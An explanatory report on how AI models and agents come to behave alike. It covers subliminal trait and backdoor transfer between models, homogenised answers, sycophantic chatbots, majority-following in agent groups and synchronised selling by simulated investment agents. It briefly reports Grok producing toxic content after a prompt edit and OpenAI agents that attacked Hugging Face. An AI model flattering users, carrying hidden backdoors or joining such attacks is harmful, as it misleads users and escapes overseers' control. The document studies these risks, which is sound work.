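In July, the trouble came from one of xAI's own instructions. Grok produced toxic content, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI then removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims from its prompt. Reid and colleagues used this instruction as an example.

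Every copy can be changed through the same single point of influence, whether by accident, by an insider or by an owner, but these risks call for different safeguards. Better tests before release can catch an accident like OpenAI's, but they would not have stopped the edit in May, which bypassed review. A technical lock that prevents any employee from changing the prompt on their own would help prevent such edits. xAI promised checks of this kind, along with a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

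An owner can pass its own tests and approve its own changes, so the safeguard against its misuse of that power has to come from outside the company. According to IT-Online, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could examine every change. Publishing prompts makes it harder to add an instruction unnoticed, but it doesn't reveal what the developer has trained into the weights. The owner's power would matter even more in a company run entirely by copies of one model.

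### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

One model can also influence another through messages, as when a minority of agents sways a larger group, or through training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait could pass between models through data that seemed unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and repeats it with openly available models. The researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 examples. They then train another copy, the student, on these examples without the instruction about cats, and ask it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each. The student often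 names the teacher's animal far more than before, although its extra training consisted only of numbers. In one test with wolves, the share of a Qwen model's answers that named them rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student shared a base model, and generally not otherwise. Their theoretical explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise, concerns models with the same starting weights. In simplified form, let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that produces the trait. If J is the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the outputs, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ. A small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

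εJᵀJΔ

where ε is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and Δ is ε|JΔ|², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights, including the part responsible for the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activity. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Different models represent the same concept in different ways, which would explain why one model's numbers usually have little effect on another.

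Later work found exceptions. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number sequences and counted how often a student named the animal with a higher probability than every control student, whose teacher had no special preference. Some of their results were:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
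| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. This advantage disappeared when Tang and colleagues used another common method, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher provides probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This is easier to explain than the result with numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. When the researchers left these names out of the calculation in a related test, the transfer dropped sharply.

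It is unclear how much subliminal learning matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. One student model named wolves in 97.9% of answers when its system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 0.9% when the prompt was different. In their tests, the effect appeared only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues produced the effect by training all the weights, though in a very small model.

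Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) can pass in the same way. In one test, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also acquired preferences similar to the teacher's, and that these often grew more than the original preference.

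Companies often train new models on text generated by older ones. If the older model has an unwanted trait, deleting every passage that mentions the trait may not stop the new model from picking it up, especially when both models come from the same base model.

### How alike the models' answers already are

Models can also become more alike without anyone making a particular change. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that had many good answers, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and had each model answer every request 50 times.

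The team compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. A DeepSeek model and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

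Training may contribute to this. Developers often use automated judges to score models' answers, and Jiang and colleagues compared such judges with 31,250 human ratings and preferences. The judges' scores matched people's less well when several answers were about equally good, or when people disagreed about them. If a judge consistently scores one of several equally popular answers higher, training will lead models to give that one.

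Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the original comparison exaggerated the effect. Any two replies to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary, so they will look more alike than replies to different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used a new baseline of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61.2% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but that share is two to three times the new baseline, whereas the old baseline was close to zero.

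The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* was a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled a set of the original answers and found that 90.2% used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many less common images. They also tried the request with 11 other subjects and found that the answers about time were among the least varied.

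Neither team could say whether people would do better. The metaphor of time as a river is very old, and a group of human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Changing the request can make answers somewhat more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the answers became much more varied on the numerical measures, but the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

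### What happens to people's writing

Similar answers from models don't necessarily make people's work similar, because people can ignore or rewrite them. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. About half of those 55 used it little or not at all, and their essays were as varied as those of people without access. Heavy users' essays were much more alike, and 68.9% more likely to take no side. Heavy users said the essays sounded less like them, but were just as satisfied with them.

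People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. A second test avoids this problem. Models from three companies used an expert's comments to revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in various directions, but all three models moved them in the same direction. The models sometimes reversed an essay's conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar.

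Other work suggests that the effect depends on what people leave to the AI. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Many of these programs need an arbitrary starting number, called a seed, and programmers have long used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs with a seed used 42, up from about two-fifths when ChatGPT came out. The wording of the code also became more alike, but the contestants' methods for solving the problems stayed as varied as before. Burtch suggests that contestants still choose the method themselves and let the AI fill in details they don't care about.

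If that is right, the variety could shrink as people hand over larger decisions. The way they prompt the AI also affects variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays and found that AI help made some features more uniform and others more varied. With one model, a more specific prompt turned a loss of variety in the depth of argument into a gain.

### What happens to people's opinions and decisions

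The GPT-4o update raised the fear that agreeable chatbots would push people further in the direction they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. It gave 63% more arguments for their initial view than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

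Conlon and Schwardmann think that people partly discounted the flattery and still learned something from the arguments. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less but did not drive them apart. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. This contrasts with the favourable reaction in OpenAI's trial, so people may like agreement only up to a point. The experiment involved short conversations about set tasks, so it is weaker evidence about someone who turns to a chatbot for weeks during a personal crisis.

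A biased AI model can move its users' opinions towards its own position. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the summary of two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, while an AI suggested how to complete their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions, and the writers' attitudes afterwards were closer to the AI's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* pointed out that if large numbers of people used the same biased model, it could sway a whole population.

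Such an influence might not make people's opinions more alike. If three people rate a policy 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and a chatbot moves each of them up by one point, they still disagree as much as before. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found a similar pattern among 4,088 Americans who each talked with one of six leading models. Most discussed policy proposals, while the rest discussed travel as a control. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The six models, all from different companies, had very similar effects, but the spread of opinion did not shrink.

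In this case the common influence may have been good. The average changes resembled those in earlier experiments where citizens studied and debated the same proposals. But a harmful influence could leave the spread of opinion just as wide, so to detect one, researchers need to compare the model's users with people who have not discussed the subject with it.

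## A thousand AI agents choosing between two meaningless options

Copies of an AI system can also become alike by seeing what other copies choose. In August 2026, *Science Advances* published an experiment in which groups of up to 1,000 AI agents settled on one of two arbitrary letters, although nobody had told them to agree and they gained nothing by doing so. An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), gives the method and the mathematics.

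### Following a majority without instructions

Half the agents start with the opinion "k" and half with "z". A program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the others with their current letters, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The answer replaces the agent's old opinion, and the program picks again. The agents have no memory of earlier questions, and the prompt doesn't mention majorities or agreement. The researchers used letters because models strongly prefer some words to others, such as "yes" to "no". They also swapped the two letters at random to cancel any remaining preference.

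The experiments covered ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all from 2024 or earlier. In groups of 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity within ten rounds in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Each round had as many questions as there were agents.

To explain the difference, the team measured how the state of the group affects one agent's choice. Let m be the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z, so that m is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone supports k. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the chance that an agent picks k was close to

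P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, differs from model to model. An agent with a β of 0 picks at random, and one with a very high β always joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest.

### How a small majority grows

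Suppose that 55 of 100 agents support k, so m is 0.10. If the majority force is 3, the next agent picks k with a probability of 64.6%, which is higher than k's current share of 55%, so k tends to gain supporters. Each time an agent is asked, there is a 29% chance that it switches from z to k (0.45 × 0.646) and a 19% chance that it switches from k to z (0.55 × 0.354). As k's lead grows, the next agent becomes more likely to pick k, and by the end of the first round k has about 73 supporters.

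If the majority force is only 0.8, the next agent has a 54.0% chance of picking k. This is less than k's current share, so the majority shrinks.

| Average number supporting k | Majority force 0.8 | Majority force 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 55 |
| After 1 round | 54 | 73 |
| After 2 rounds | 53 | 89 |
| After 3 rounds | 53 | 95 |
| After 4 rounds | 52 | 98 |

A majority fades away if the force is below 1, but if the force is above 1, even an evenly split group will develop a majority, because chance soon puts one letter slightly ahead. Neither letter is better than the other, so a vote of 1,000 to 0 may reflect only which one happened to get ahead early.

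Unanimity requires a stronger force than a lasting majority. When everyone supports k, an agent still picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β), or 0.25% if the force, β, is 3. At that force, a group of 100 has a dissenter about once every four rounds, but a group of 1,000 has two or three per round. The force must exceed ½ ln N, where N is the group size, to keep dissent below one agent per round. This threshold is 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by calculating the size of the group's random fluctuations.

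### Why larger groups fail to agree

Larger groups need a stronger majority force to agree, but for most models the force weakened as the group grew. A model's critical group size is the point where its force drops below what the group needs. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. Above the critical size, the time needed to agree grows exponentially with the number of agents, so in practice the group never agrees. When 150 Llama agents failed to agree in one simulation, the researchers split them by opinion and ran the process again. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

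The critical size grew exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares the results with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people who can supposedly hold together as a group without rigid rules. The comparison is loose because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents saw only simple choices.

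The reason the force weakens is less clear. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether weak models lose count in long lists, and found that counting ability did not explain the results. When asked which letter was more common in nearly balanced lists of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, more often than GPT-4 Turbo, but it could not follow a majority in groups as small as 20.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement on newer models and reached a different conclusion. When the prompt added the vote count to the list, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling with group size, which suggests that the limit came from reading the list. The two findings are compatible if GPT-4o can count the letters but doesn't do so reliably when asked which opinion it wants to support. If so, a designer who shows agents a running tally for convenience could make them conform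 more.

Itkin found no limit on group size for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or a DeepSeek model. But he tested only whether a majority would last, which requires a force above 1. The DeepSeek model's force stayed at about 1.9. That is enough for a lasting majority in a group of any size, but by the ½ ln N rule it is enough for unanimity only in groups of up to about 45 agents.

### Groups that settle on the option their members like less

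Models do have preferences about most real questions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a preference h to the formula:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A preference for the first option works like a head start of size h. Suppose the force is 3 and h is 0.2. An evenly split group will move towards the first option. But if 90% of the agents start with the second option, m is −0.8, and the next agent picks the first with a probability of 2.7%. The group stays with the second option, even though every member prefers the first.

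The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, in groups of 50 agents. When agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the group always moved towards "gender self-identification". When 45 of the 50 started with "biological sex classification", almost every run ended there. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group chose renewable energy from every starting point. The team calculated that groups could get stuck on the opposite of their usual choice on about 60% of the pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. The researchers call this "collective misalignment", whether or not the resulting choice is harmful.

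A temporary influence can therefore have a lasting effect. The team added 35 agents that always supported the second opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents. When the team later removed the 35, the original 50 stayed with the second opinion. OpenAI could undo its faulty update by restoring an earlier model, but that would not help here, because the agents' weights never changed. Someone would have to change the opinions the agents see. The paper's summary refers to "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but in this example they made up 41% of the enlarged group. On the topic of energy, even 225 adversarial agents had no lasting effect.

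### How a group acquires a bias that its members lack

In these experiments, each agent saw everyone's opinion. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) gave agents much less information. Its naming game pairs two agents at random, and each picks a name from a list of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games but isn't told that it belongs to a group. The game rewards agents for matching their partner, not for agreement across the group.

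Even so, groups of 24 agents ended up using a single name. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also agreed, at a similar speed.

Some names won far more often than others, although equally good names should win equally often. This happened even with models that had shown no preference on their first move. The researchers traced the cause in a simpler game with two names, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time in its first game, which is consistent with having no preference, but 56.3% of the time by its third.

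The difference came from how the model responded to its own history. After two failed matches, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while an agent that had played Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1%. Testing a single agent with an empty memory could not have revealed this. In a group, each choice of M made M more common in other agents' memories, so the small imbalance grew.

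*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied the same game with socially loaded words. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Four models had nearly the same individual preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of agents running two of the models settled on "her", while groups running the other two settled on "his".

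Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of the time in groups of three, 72.0% in groups of ten, 98.1% in groups of 100, and every time in groups of 1,000. Early luck often determines the winner in small groups, but it averages out in large ones, where the model's built-in tendencies determine the outcome. For some words, the outcome became certain only in groups of around 10,000, so a trial with a few dozen agents could miss a bias that would appear in full deployment.

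### How many determined agents it takes to change a convention

Once a group had agreed on a name, Ashery and colleagues introduced agents that always used the other name. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention. In the AI groups, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group was using.

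A convention was easy to overturn if the group would rarely have chosen that name by itself. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the weaker name abandoned it without any committed agents. An attacker who knows a group's tendencies could therefore cause a large change with very few agents, but only in the direction the group already favours. A security team that assumes the same tipping point for every group could greatly overestimate or underestimate the percentage of agents an attacker needs.

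### When difference pays

Agents may agree because they are alike to begin with, or because they adjust their choices to match others. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) call the first primary monoculture and the second strategic monoculture. To separate the two, they asked 16 models and 301 people in the US to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward if their answer matched an unseen partner's, and the rest earned one if it differed. The partners could not communicate.

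| How often two partners gave the same answer | No reward for matching or differing | Matching rewarded | Difference rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column shows primary monoculture, and the change from it to the other columns shows the strategic part. Models adjusted in the right direction whether they were rewarded for matching or for differing. They gave the number 1 in 5.8% of answers with no reward and in 78.8% when rewarded for matching. They were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing.

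Copies have trouble giving different answers because they reason alike. If two copies both avoid Paris and look for an obscure city, they may well find the same one. Two copies with the same prompt and no randomness will always match, however well they understand the task. The models do seem to have understood the task, since their written reasoning usually discussed obscure answers when differing was rewarded.

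The models could produce many valid answers. When the researchers asked each model to list up to 100 and then pick one at random, two copies matched only 12% of the time. Choosing words more randomly also helped copies give different answers, but it made them worse at matching when the task called for it. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered matches by only two percentage points when the task rewarded different answers. Pairing different models was more effective (last row of the table).

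This matters wherever agents do better by spreading out, for instance when they search for different faults or avoid the same crowded road. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms hiring from a pool in which half the applicants are highly productive. Each firm's AI can read either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If one AI reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, 73% of each firm's new staff are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same type of document.

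### When the majority is wrong

A group that agrees on a meaningless letter does no harm, and a shared convention can be useful. The danger in real tasks is that an agent will abandon a correct answer because others have given a wrong one. Tests for this are modeled on the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which actors gave an obviously wrong answer to a visual question before the real participant spoke. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% when one actor gave the right answer.

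Tests of whether AI models conform have produced conflicting results, but two studies found that they do. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up by De Marzo's team in which models answered simple visual questions perfectly when alone but often gave wrong answers after seeing a group do so. They conformed more when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges than when it described them as children or chatbots. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked leading models the same question many times, with and without an invented consensus, and also found conformity.

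*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no conformity. Two Llama models resisted a unanimous wrong majority in at least 99% of trials. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, conformed only when the prompt named the Asch experiment. Models have probably read many descriptions of that experiment, so in some studies they may be reproducing its result. A developer who wants to know whether agents will defend a correct answer therefore needs to test them on the actual task, without cues that identify the test.

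The majority force can act only on an agent that sees other agents' choices, so a simple precaution is for a company to have each agent record its answer before seeing the others'. This preserves whatever independence the agents had, although copies may still share the same error.

De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not that the agents can work together on complex tasks. The agents had no tools and no work to divide, unlike the OpenAI agents that formed a group and attacked Hugging Face.

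### Moltbook, a forum for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit that opened in January 2026, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, though people may watch. The agents post in topic-based communities and vote on one another's contributions. Many of them also work elsewhere as personal assistants or programmers, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

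The site has had more than 2.8 million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted only about 185,000 active ones, which had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Their activity had many of the same statistical patterns as activity on human forums. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on each community's norms and enforced them.

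This is weaker evidence than the naming game, although it looks like the same effect on a much larger scale. In the naming game, the experimenters controlled what each agent saw, so they could attribute the agreement to the other agents' choices. On Moltbook, agents might write alike because they run on similar models, or because those models learned from human forums how members of a community behave.

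People may also have written or directed some of the posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the site as having no humans in the loop, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* acknowledges a continuing debate about whether humans are present and whether the site verifies that its users are agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an *MIT Technology Review* article that called Moltbook "peak AI theater" and a *New York Post* report that posts about an AI takeover appeared to be a prank by humans.

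Security was another weakness. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed database containing millions of the site's access keys. Agents use these keys to identify themselves, so anyone who obtained an agent's key could presumably have posted as that agent.

Even an agent that writes its own posts may be following its owner's instructions about what to say. Agents did not have to link their accounts to a human operator, so it is hard to tell from the posts how much of the apparent agreement arose among the agents and how much came from people.

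## Investment agents that sell at the same time

Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages or seeing one another's choices. In a stock market, one agent's sale lowers the price, and the lower price may cause other agents to sell. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Saurabh Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. The number of agents that shared a model had little effect on how far the whole market fell. The falls came mainly from automatic safety rules that made the agents sell at the same time.

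### How the simulated agents invest

The simulated market consists of shares in 20 large US companies, plus cash. Each agent forms an opinion of every company's prospects. Part of the opinion is common to all AI models, part is specific to the provider of the agent's model, and part reflects the client's own circumstances. Agents also expect recent price trends to continue, as language models tend to do.

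The agent uses these opinions to adjust the client's portfolio. It keeps between 30% and 90% of the money in shares, depending on how much risk the client accepts, and holds somewhat more of the companies it rates highly. It adjusts the portfolio only when the client talks to it. The chance of a conversation is 10% after a day when the market has not moved, and 40% after a move twice the usual size.

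A risk check runs every day, even if the client says nothing. Half the agents have a volatility limit, which makes them sell when prices swing too much. For a client with 60% in shares, the limit is 12% a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility reaches 24%, the agent halves the shareholding to 30%. Three in ten agents have a loss limit, which makes them halve the client's shareholding when the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak and restore it once the portfolio is within 7.5% of the peak.

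The agents complete their trades the same day, and these trades move prices. The price change grows with the square root of the buying or selling that other investors have not yet absorbed, so four times as much selling lowers a price only twice as far. The change fades over the following weeks.

For comparison, Kohli also simulated a robo-adviser, an older kind of automated service. It has the same opinions and rules but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on different days for different clients.

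The simulated agents are not language models. They follow formulas, and only some of the numbers in those formulas come from measurements:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Daily share returns | 20 US companies, 1990–2022 | Measured |
| Providers' market shares | 80.5%, 10.9%, 5.9%, 1.8% and 1.0% | Measured, but for all chatbot use, not investing |
| Overlap between different providers' models | 48% | Estimated from language models trading in another simulation |
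| Part of an opinion specific to the client | 40% | Assumed |
| Agents' share of the stock market | 5%, varied from 1% to 15% | Assumed |
| Agents with a volatility limit | 50% | Assumed |
| Agents with a loss limit | 30% | Assumed |

### About two independent opinions

Kohli applied the effective-number formula to the agents' opinions. Two agents that use the same provider have a correlation of 0.6, because 40% of each opinion is personal. Two agents with different providers have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.48, or 0.29. Given the providers' market shares, there is a 66% chance that two agents use the same one, so the average correlation is

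0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.29 = 0.49

The effective number of independent investors in a very large group is 1/0.49, or about 2.0, so millions of clients would have roughly the same variety of opinion as two independent investors. Even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise this number only to 3.5, because their models would still overlap.

The result depends heavily on the assumed personal share of 40%. The effective number would be 1.5 if the share were 20%, and 6.1 if it were 80%.

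### Why the whole market falls

Kohli measured the harm as the market fall that agents cause over five trading days, at the level that only the worst 1% of such periods exceed. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

These falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those under the robo-adviser. The ratios are imprecise because Kohli used only three simulated histories for each comparison. For example, when agents managed 5% of the market, the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79.

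The falls did not grow when more agents used the same model. An agent mostly judges which shares to hold, so it sells some companies' shares to buy another's. Thousands of agents with the same judgements can push one share up and another down while the market average hardly moves. The risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell the same proportion of every share they hold, and agents tend to do this on the same days. Kohli set each client's volatility limit in proportion to the client's shareholding, so cautious and adventurous clients reach their limits at nearly the same time, when market volatility passes about 20% a year.

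Agents judging companies alike and agents selling at the same time are separate problems. Two clients' agents may disagree about every company and still sell on the same morning because they have the same risk limit, while two that agree about every company may sell weeks apart because their limits differ. Replacing one agent's model would help with shared opinions but would not change a shared limit.

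In some runs, the market fell less with a single provider than with independent opinions. This follows from the square-root rule. Suppose the agents' opinions have left one share with 100 units of unabsorbed buying and another with 100 units of unabsorbed selling. If agents now sell 20 units of each, the effect on the first price goes from √100 to √80, and on the second from −√100 to −√120, so each price falls by about 1. Without the earlier trades, the same sales would have lowered each price by √20, or about 4.5. This advantage largely disappeared when Kohli assumed that prices move in direct proportion to sales, so it is not a good reason to put every client on one model.

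Selling can also feed on itself. If every 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of κ%, an initial fall grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − κ)

A κ of 0.5 doubles the fall, and a κ of 0.8 multiplies it by five. In the simulation, κ stayed small because the square-root rule weakens each further round of selling. Most of the damage came from agents responding together to the same outside event, with little spiral afterward. But in Kohli's results, this depends heavily on other investors continuing to buy. When those investors withdrew more sharply under stress, one of three simulated markets collapsed.

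### Making the agents sell at different times

Kohli tested several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Change | Effect on the market falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers | No clear effect |
| Personal part of opinions raised from 40% to 80% | 6% larger |
| Strong random noise added to each opinion | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
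| Cap on agents' total daily trading | 35% smaller |
| Different risk limits for different clients | 52% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

Having ten equally popular providers did not help, because the agents still had the same selling rules. Random noise made the agents trade so often that it also cost clients money. The cap took effect when the agents' combined trading passed 20% of the market's normal daily volume, and then limited them to 10%.

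The 63% reduction includes the effect of the cap, so different limits and slower trading did not produce all of it. In the combined test, the cap applied on only 0.7% of days, but those could easily have been the days with the heaviest selling, which matter most for Kohli's measure. A much tighter cap reduced the falls by 59% on its own but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

The best remedy also depends on which rule the agents follow. When every agent had a volatility limit, giving clients different limits reduced the falls by 65%, while spreading trades over five days reduced them by only 19%. When every agent had a loss limit, spreading trades reduced the falls by 34%, while varying the limits had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss at different times, so there is less to gain from varying that limit. But each agent that reaches the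 limit sells half its client's shares at once, so spreading those sales over several days makes the falls smaller.

All clients would keep their protection under these changes, though some would sell later than others. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients overall. The combined measures reduced the falls by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions.

Kohli replayed real share prices from past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the agents deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they made the lowest point slightly less severe, because they sold early and bought back before prices reached the bottom. Synchronised selling seems most dangerous in a sudden crash, when other investors have little time to step in.

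### Crowded shares and compromised providers

Shared opinions can still do harm by leading many clients to buy or sell shares in the same few companies. When Kohli made agents act more strongly on their opinions, price distortions between shares grew from 3.3% to 4.5%, while the distortion of the whole market barely changed. A client with shares in one of those companies could lose a lot even if the market as a whole was calm.

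Making opinions more personal reduced these distortions by 10% to 15%, while adding providers reduced them by 5% at most. Kohli recommends using a variety of models to remedy crowding, but these results suggest that more providers would help little as long as their models tend to favor the same companies.

The number of providers matters far more when something goes wrong at one of them. Kohli simulated five days of false bad news, which an attacker might plant in a model's data source. The market fell by 1.05% when the news reached only the provider with 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equally popular providers. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, regardless of how many providers there were.

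This test also shows a limit to the main result. Shared judgement caused little market-wide selling in ordinary conditions because agents disagreed mainly about which shares to hold. False news made them pessimistic about shares in general, and the whole market fell. A real language model might react to true but alarming news by advising every client to move into cash. Similar judgement would then itself cause clients to sell at the same time, and using different models could help if they interpret the news differently.

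### The flash crash of 2010

Automatic selling caused trouble long before language models. In October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a set of formulas for selling as prices fell. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much shorter and started with a single seller. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length and adds an analysis of the trading records.

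At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes as the price fell rapidly. By 2:45 p.m., buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

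The program did stagger its sale by splitting it into smaller trades. But its pace depended on trading volume, so it would sell twice as fast if volume doubled in a panic. Spreading out a sale helps only if it gives new buyers enough time to arrive. Kohli's agents sold over five days, regardless of trading volume.

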